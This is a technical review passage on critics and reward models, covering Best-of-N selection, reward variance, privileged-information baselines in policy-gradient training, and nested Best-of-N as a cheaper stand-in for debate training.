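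The same limit appeared with a much stronger model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, its accuracy leveled off 9 points below pass@8.

Having the judge score solutions side by side can reduce bias that remains when it scores one solution repeatedly. On one math problem, 67 of the 128 solutions gave the same wrong answer and 45 gave the right one, so voting would have picked the wrong answer. The wrong solutions left out a case. When the judge scored one of them alone, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20. In one such group, the judge detected that the answers differed and then found the missing case.

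SCORPIO's best accuracy on math and puzzles was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest rival method's. SCORPIO also matched the rival's best result while lowering the total cost of generating and judging candidates by 17–41%.

Using a different judge can also reduce bias. The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate was correct after 20 rounds of SCORPIO, on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.5-4B generated all the candidates.

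| Judge | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B itself | 67.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0% | 71.6% |

This comparison matches the number of rounds but not the cost. The larger judge may not have cost more, because the group's September 2026 price list puts GPT-OSS-20B at half the price of Qwen3.5-4B per output token. A more important omission is a baseline in which GPT-OSS-20B solves the problems itself. If it could reach 75% on HMMT by itself, there would be no reason to pay for 128 candidates from the smaller model.

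### Mixed-outcome tasks and early stopping

The OpenHands critic can also be deployed, because it needs only the record of a coding agent's attempt. Only 4% of its real-world training records had outcome labels, so Wang and colleagues also trained it to predict 24 features, such as insufficient testing, that a language model had labeled across all the records. Its picks passed 73.8% of the time at best-of-8, compared with 57.9% for random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without these features.

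All three figures cover only the 148 mixed-outcome tasks out of 500. On the other 352, all eight attempts passed or all eight failed, so no critic could make a difference. Leaving those tasks out is reasonable in a test of the critic, and it doesn't change recovery, because including them would shrink the critic's gain and the oracle's gain by the same factor. But a user has to run the agent on every task. Over the whole benchmark, the critic's gain is 148/500 × 15.9 = 4.7 percentage points, for at least eight times the cost of a single attempt.

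The eight attempts also came from two models, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The critic beat random choice by 14.8 points when choosing among four candidates from the combined pool, but by only 3.9 points among four from Sonnet and 2.6 among four from Opus. These comparisons use different sets of mixed-outcome tasks, but much of the larger gain probably came from telling the two models' work apart. A user could get that part of the gain by always running the better model.

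Wang and colleagues also tried early stopping, in which the agent makes one attempt at a time and the system accepts the first with a critic score above 0.5. This took 1.35 attempts on average and beat random choice by 17.7 points, slightly more than best-of-8 did. In the worked example above, accepting the first candidate that the slow critic passes takes an average of 7.3 units, compared with 24 for best-of-8, and is slightly more accurate.

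The average of 1.35 attempts again covers only the mixed-outcome tasks. When every attempt at a task fails, a good critic rejects them all and the agent uses all eight allowed attempts. The average over the full benchmark could therefore be much higher.

The critic trained only on benchmark-style data selected worse than chance at best-of-8, yet using it with the same stopping rule produced a gain of 12.9 points. Both results could be correct if that critic's scores were misleading only at the very top of its scale, but the combination is odd, which is another reason for caution.

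### Time per step on a robot

For a robot, delay may be the most important drawback of test-time scaling. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) measures this delay for π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the policy proposes N short sequences of movements, and a value function picks one. The value function reuses the policy's internal representation of the images, which helps limit the computation needed for scoring.

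| N | Time per decision | Relative to N = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 146 ms | 1.00 |
| 2 | 160 ms | 1.09 |
| 4 | 184 ms | 1.26 |
| 8 | 233 ms | 1.59 |
| 16 | 325 ms | 2.22 |
| 32 | 511 ms | 3.49 |

The times fit a fixed period of about 135 milliseconds plus just under 12 milliseconds for each candidate, probably because the policy processes the images once and then generates the candidates in parallel. Using N to estimate the relative running time would greatly overstate it here, since 32 candidates take only about three and a half times as long as one.

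On four simulated tasks in which the robot had to pick up an object, average success was highest at N = 32, but only marginally higher than at 8 or 16. Korniak and colleagues used 32 in simulation, where delay doesn't matter, and suggest 8 for a real robot. The best N also depends on the hardware. They took the measurements on a GH200, which is a data-center processor. A smaller chip on board a robot might slow down more with each candidate.

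### What a test-time scaling curve has to report

A curve shows test-time scaling only if the paper states what the critic sees and how much total compute was used to generate and judge the candidates. The curve must also cover the full set of tasks, and the paper must compare it with at least one other way of using the same amount of compute.

Yao and colleagues come close to this standard. In their method, CER, a language model judges unfinished attempts by criteria written for each task, and the agent continues only the promising ones. The results cover all 500 tasks, and the token counts include the tokens used for judging. The table shows results for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

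| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random attempt | 58.6% | 3.15 million |
| CER, judging after up to 20 steps | 64.8% | 3.96 million |
| CER, judging after up to 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.14 million |
| Best judge of eight finished attempts | 63.4% | 25.95 million |
| Oracle selection from eight finished attempts | 76.2% | 25.19 million |

Judging finished attempts gained 4.8 points over a random attempt for about eight times the tokens, while the 60-step version of CER gained 9.0 points for about three times the tokens. A plot against N would not have shown most of this advantage, which comes from abandoning poor attempts before they use many tokens.

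The token counts leave out the work of building CER's bank of lessons, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from earlier attempts with known test results. For each task, the group removed the lessons derived from that task but kept those from the rest of the benchmark. A user would have to collect and test similar attempts before using CER, though the bank can serve many later tasks. CER also pauses the agent while the judge works, so using fewer tokens does not guarantee a shorter wait. The main comparison does not include a single attempt with three times the usual token budget, so some of the gain might be achievable without a critic.

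## Whether Best-of-N results predict the results of training

The critic with the higher Best-of-N curve may not train the better policy, because Best-of-N uses only the order of a critic's scores, while most training methods also use the distances between them. A reliable prediction would be useful because developers build many critics to train policies, and measuring a Best-of-N curve takes much less compute than a training run.

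A critic that ranks all answers correctly matches oracle selection at every N, because it picks the best candidate from any pool. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a critic can still train a policy far more slowly than a critic that gets almost every comparison wrong.

### Reward variance

The proof concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. Each update makes the policy's answers more likely if they score above its average and less likely if they score below it, with larger changes for scores further from the average. Reward variance is the variance of the critic's scores across the policy's answers to one prompt. If it is close to zero, the updates hardly change the policy.

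In the library task, suppose that two critics score the three opening moves like this:

| | Cautious critic | Bold critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about free days and upper limits | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Asks what to name the function | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Submits code at once | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Success with Best-of-4 | 46.1% | 45.1% |
| Reward variance | 0.00014 | 0.14 |
| Initial rate of improvement in training | 0.0007 | 0.022 |

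The cautious critic has all three moves in the right order, while the bold critic swaps the last two. The bottom row assumes that the policy has one adjustable number for each move. The chance of success then starts to rise at the rate

Σₐ π(a)² · (r(a) − r̄) · (Q(a) − V),

where π(a) is the probability of move a, r(a) is its critic score and r̄ is the policy's average critic score. The bold critic is slightly worse at selection, but training with it starts about 33 times as fast.

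Rescaling can remove much of this difference. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, dividing each critic's scores by their standard deviation gives almost equal rates, 0.056 and 0.059. But when the scores in a group hardly differ, the division also amplifies any noise in them.

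For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the expected true score by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1/v^(1/3), where v is the average reward variance at the start. Dividing v by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. A critic can rank all the likely answers correctly and still give them almost identical scores, so training can take arbitrarily long even with a perfectly accurate critic.

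In the opposite construction, a critic gives one good answer a much higher score than any other and ranks the rest wrongly. Training then finds the good answer quickly if the policy already writes it reasonably often. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, but the minimum training time above also applies to ordinary language models. Both results assume exact gradients.

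### A perfectly accurate critic that trained slowly

To test the theory, the group trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that does not divide by the standard deviation. A large reward model supplied the true score. The group trained five critics on its labels, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth critic was the true score, altered to bring the answers' scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of the critics, after the group put them all on the same overall scale.

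| Critic | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True score with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed critic would have the highest possible Best-of-N curve, but the policy's true score rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate critics. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), the policy improved faster with one learned critic than with the true score. But with longer training, the policies trained with learned critics stopped improving sooner, and their true scores could fall because of over-optimization.

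After one epoch, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of reward variance and overall accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These figures cover only a few critics, one of which the group had built to separate accuracy from variance. Among the five ordinary critics, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's answers, so those five alone could not show which property mattered. The experiment shows that a perfect ranking is not enough for fast training, but it does not show how often real critics rank answers well and still train a policy slowly.

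Reward variance also depends on the policy. A critic may give clearly different scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When the group trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. Training with the reward model that had the highest reward variance for every policy raised that model's own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true scores did not rise to match.

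### The same critics under Best-of-N and PPO

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same critics for both Best-of-N selection and training. They trained ten reward models from one Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn defined the true score while the other nine served as critics, giving 90 combinations. They measured the gain in true score from optimizing against the critic, divided by the gain from optimizing against the true score directly.

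Critics' accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their Best-of-N results and 0.61 with their PPO results. Critics with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

The group also tried to predict the PPO results from small tests with five responses per prompt, including a Best-of-5 test. The Best-of-5 result predicted them moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67, but no better than simple accuracy at ordering pairs of those responses, which had the same correlation. Calibration error had almost no relation to the PPO results, with a correlation of 0.06.

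A critic's accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted its Best-of-N results, while its accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones best predicted its PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the critic increasingly has to judge good responses.

All ten critics came from the same base model and differed mainly in label noise. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they are not 90 independent tests.

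### Best-of-K curves and human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared several measures of a critic with human opinions of the policies it trained. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has one part with 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses and another with right-or-wrong tasks in math, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. In the second part, each prompt has 32 responses from a single model. The group drew curves for Best-of-K, their name for Best-of-N, with K from 1 to 32, and summarized each curve in three numbers:

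- the highest point on the curve,
- the value at K = 32, and
- the average squared difference between the true score of the critic's pick and that of the best available response.

The first two numbers are equal unless the critic over-optimizes before K = 32, as many did on the programming tasks. The third is the average vertical gap between the oracle's curve and the critic's. This is because true scores here are 0 or 1, so the squared difference is 1 when the critic picks a wrong answer when a right one was available, and 0 otherwise.

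For the training test, nine reward models were each used to build a dataset from the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in each pair, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the ranking. The group trained a copy of the Llama model on each dataset with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena visitors in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

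The trained policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the original Llama model's rating was 1178. Training with four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the original, though these differences were within the margin of error.

The critic's pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of up to 0.77 in the group's main summary. On the right-or-wrong tasks, pairwise accuracy and AUROC also predicted the ratings better than the three curve measures did. This is surprising because the training data came from Best-of-16 selection, with each critic's pick as the preferred response.

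Part of the explanation is that the curves measured correctness, while visitors voted for the responses they liked. Only half of each training pair came from the top of the ranking, so the critic's judgment of ordinary responses mattered too. Frick and colleagues add that curve measures may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to over-optimization than DPO.

With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The group also compared many measures and categories, so the best of them probably looks better than it would in a new experiment.

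### RewardBench 2 and seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, on seven sets of tasks. The models' average results correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. Accuracy on a prepared set of answers therefore predicts Best-of-16 results well, at least across a wide range of reward models.

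They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on their evaluation tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but every well-matched reward model with a benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5 produced a policy at about the DPO level. A lead of nearly 19 points on the benchmark therefore made little or no difference in training, although benchmark scores continued to track Best-of-N results.

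PPO results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from Llama Instruct, and these often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those in PPO also lowered results, but by less. The gap remained in repeat runs with a smaller penalty for drifting from the original policy.

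Malik and colleagues do not establish why ancestry matters so much. It may be because Best-of-16 can return only answers that the original policy wrote, whereas PPO can move toward answers that policy would hardly ever write. A reward model with a different ancestry might judge the original policy's answers accurately but these new answers poorly. A Best-of-N curve drawn at the start of training would not show this.

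They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. They advise developers to follow the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself. For Best-of-N, they consider the benchmark suitable for choosing a ready-made reward model.

### Which information a baseline may use

In 2026, several groups gave training-time information to a different kind of critic, the value function in policy-gradient training. Its usual job there is to provide a baseline. If h is the text so far, y is the next token, R is the final reward and b is the baseline, the update is proportional to

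(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | h),

where ∇ log π(y | h) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make token y more likely. Without a baseline, every token in a successful answer gets the same push, even if the problem is so easy that success says little about the answer. Subtracting the expected reward makes the updates less noisy.

The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it does not depend on which token the policy picks next. Its average contribution is

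b · Σ_y π(y | h) · ∇ log π(y | h) = b · ∇ Σ_y π(y | h) = b · ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A reference answer meets this condition, since it exists before the policy writes anything. So do a grading rubric and other, independent attempts at the same problem, together with their results.

Later tokens of the same attempt do not meet the condition in general, because they can depend on the token in question. The same is true of the attempt's final reward and any later feedback on it from a grader or a user. If the baseline equaled the final reward, for example, R − b would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

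Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased update direction. GRPO violates it by including an attempt's own reward in the group average. With K attempts in the group, this only multiplies the update by (K − 1)/K, before any division by the standard deviation.

### When training uses the critic's ranking

A baseline is the same for every token that could come next, so it cannot favor one over another. The actual results do that. Many methods, however, let the critic do some of this work too, and a number λ between 0 and 1 controls how much. If V(h) is the critic's prediction now and V(h′) its prediction after the next token, the two extremes are:

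- λ = 1: advantage = R − V(h)
- λ = 0: advantage = V(h′) − V(h), with R in place of V(h′) after the last token

At λ = 0, the critic's estimate of the next situation determines the advantage, much as it determined the agent's choices in the ALFWorld experiment. Errors in its ranking then push the policy in the wrong direction. At λ = 1, the same errors make the updates noisier but do not bias them. A Best-of-N test is therefore more relevant to training with a low λ, or to methods such as SWEET-RL that build training pairs from the critic's ranking, than to training with λ = 1.

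Researchers usually judge a baseline by its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R).

EV is 1 if every result is predicted perfectly and 0 if the predictions are no better than a constant. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, so a higher EV means that the advantages vary less.

A critic's EV may not reflect how well it ranks answers. The critic in the earlier example, which scores every answer 0.9 on easy problems and 0.1 on hard ones, has an EV of 0.64 but a flat Best-of-N curve. In the library task, a critic that outputs the exact Q-value of each opening move has the best possible Best-of-N curve for that move, but its EV is only 0.13 because most of the variation in results comes from later events.

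EV also depends on what the critic is predicting. In one version of their training, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, computed the critic's targets with λ = 0.99, so the targets depended partly on the critic's earlier predictions. EV measured against these targets quickly approached 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. When they trained the critic on the actual rewards and measured EV against those, EV was lower and the training improved.

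### What hidden information added in 2026

All four of the following studies gave a value function information that the policy did not have. Three of them compare versions with and without it:

| Study and setting | Extra information for the critic | Effect on the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venkatraman and colleagues, four experiments on reasoning tasks | Answers, solved Sudoku grids or other attempts | Higher training reward in all four |
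| Liang and colleagues, competition math | Other attempts, marked right or wrong | Test accuracy 6.8 and 3.7 points higher for two policies |
| Liang and colleagues, competition math | Reference answer only | Test accuracy 2.1 and 0.6 points higher |
| Qi and colleagues, 40,300 math problems | Reference answer | Faster training and higher test accuracy |
| Qi and colleagues, 1,460 math problems | Reference answer | Faster training, but test accuracy peaked earlier |
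| Qi and colleagues, writing graded by rubrics | The rubric | No improvement |

In the experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, λ was 1, so the extra information could help only by making the updates less noisy. Tasks with larger gains in EV also had larger gains in reward. Both gains were smallest on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles with eight attempts per problem, and largest on Sudoku. On a task about predicting what programs do, the critic had no reference answer. It saw only the other three attempts at the same problem and their rewards, and still beat both an ordinary value function and the group average.

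*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) developed this use of other attempts into a method called πPPO. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem. When the critic evaluates one attempt, it also reads two of the others, one labeled as a success and one as a failure. If the other seven all had the same result, it reads two of those, and if they all failed, it also reads the reference answer.

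With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, πPPO averaged 50.3% on five math competitions. Ordinary PPO averaged 43.5%, GRPO 45.2%, and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, 46.2%. Removing the labels, or always showing two attempts with the same result, eliminated most of the gain. With a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters, the policy still averaged 47.8%.

The small gain from the reference answer alone makes sense. A value function has to predict whether this particular policy will succeed from the current point in a solution. The reference answer shows where the solution should end, but not which approaches the policy can complete or where it tends to go wrong. Other attempts by the same policy contain evidence about both.

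Liang and colleagues also tested how well their critics ranked partial solutions. They estimated each partial solution's true value by letting the policy finish it 256 times, then asked the critics to pick the most promising of several partial solutions to the same problem, all at a similar stage. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the πPPO critic's accuracy near the end of the attempts was about 50%, against 15% for the ordinary PPO critic. The test resembles Best-of-N, and training with the more accurate critic also produced the better policy.

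However, the candidates came from different attempts, not from alternative next steps after the same text. The group tested single steps by comparing the change in the critic's prediction with the change in the estimated true value. For analysis and calculation steps, about 90% of the total, the correlation was about 0.2 for πPPO and close to zero for ordinary PPO. Yet ordinary PPO had raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 14.2% to 43.5%. The training used λ = 1, so the rewards could improve the policy even though the critic's predictions barely reflected which steps helped.

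Qi and colleagues used only one attempt per problem, so there is no group average to use instead of the critic, which makes the critic more important. Showing the critic the answer to a math problem only makes the ideal prediction easier to learn, as with the solved Sudoku grid.

Results on training problems can mislead, as their small dataset shows. It contained only problems that the policy could already solve, and the informed critic helped the policy fit them faster. With that critic, accuracy on AIME 2025, a separate competition, also rose faster at first but started falling sooner. Venkatraman and colleagues report training rewards, which would not reveal such a decline.

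The rubric experiment is the clearest example of EV failing to predict training results. The critic that saw the rubric had a higher EV, but the policy trained with it was no better. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for a better baseline to matter.

### Why a better baseline may not matter

Averaging over more attempts also reduces noise, so the benefit of a better baseline depends on how many attempts go into each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. During training, the PPO critics received reference answers and solutions for math problems, and hidden tests and the computer's target state for command-line tasks.

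| Task | Attempts per update | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 4 and 16 | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points |
| Math | 1,024 and 4,096 | GRPO level or ahead |
| Command line | 128 and 512 | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points |
| Command line | 2,048 | All methods within 0.6 points |

Wei and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

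expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B).

A cosine of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction. B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine that remains after unlimited averaging. Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, while a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts, the cosines are 0.64 and 0.30, so the critic helps a great deal. With 10,000 attempts, they are 0.90 and 0.95, because averaging removes almost all of the noise but none of the error due to the critic.

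That error comes from relying on the critic's predictions instead of actual results. In math, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on those predictions, while versions that gave more weight to actual results matched GRPO by the end. The group confirmed the formula by measuring gradients in simulated control tasks, but not with language models.

Compute use followed the same pattern. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation. These tasks had only one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

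These comparisons test a critic with extra information against no critic, so they do not isolate the value of the information. But they help explain why the other studies disagree. A better-informed baseline helps most when attempts are few, tasks are long and an ordinary critic predicts poorly, as in Sudoku. It helps little when the updates already contain little noise. None of these conditions concerns how a critic ranks actions.

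### Nested Best-of-N in place of debate training

In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. Training the models to win such debates takes a lot of compute. In 2026, researchers used nested Best-of-N as a stand-in that takes less compute, and argued that success in this test is necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

In one possible version of the procedure, a debater writes eight opening arguments, and its opponent writes eight replies to each. The judge's scores determine the most damaging reply to each opening. The debater then uses the opening that holds up best against its most damaging reply. This takes 64 replies but changes neither model. The researcher can then check whether the judge reaches the right answer more often than with ordinary samples.

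The "not sufficient" half of the claim fits the evidence well. The compressed critic of Razin and colleagues would have passed any Best-of-N test, but training against it was slow. In debate, training might also find ways to mislead the judge that rarely appear in 64 samples.

The "necessary" half is not always true. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are excellent, with a true score of 1, and the rest are split equally between middling answers (0.6) and poor ones (0.2). A critic scores excellent answers 1, poor ones 0.001 and middling ones 0, so it wrongly ranks poor answers just above middling ones.

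| N | Average true score of the selected answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.58 |

At N = 4, the pool rarely includes the excellent answer, and the critic usually picks a poor one, so a researcher who tested only at this N would reject the critic. But in policy-gradient training with exact gradients and no penalty for drift, the tiny difference in score between poor and middling answers has little effect, while the large score for the excellent answer eventually makes the policy write it almost every time. This example uses the same idea as the proof by Razin and colleagues that an almost completely inaccurate critic can train a policy quickly.

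Real critics are rarely so lopsided. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, critics that ranked answers better usually trained better policies, and the weakest reward models of Malik and colleagues also gave weaker results in PPO. A failed Best-of-N test is therefore a good reason to look for a problem before training, especially if training will use only the critic's ranking. Before rejecting the critic, a researcher could try a larger N and check how far apart its scores are, since either might reveal a rare answer that training could make common.
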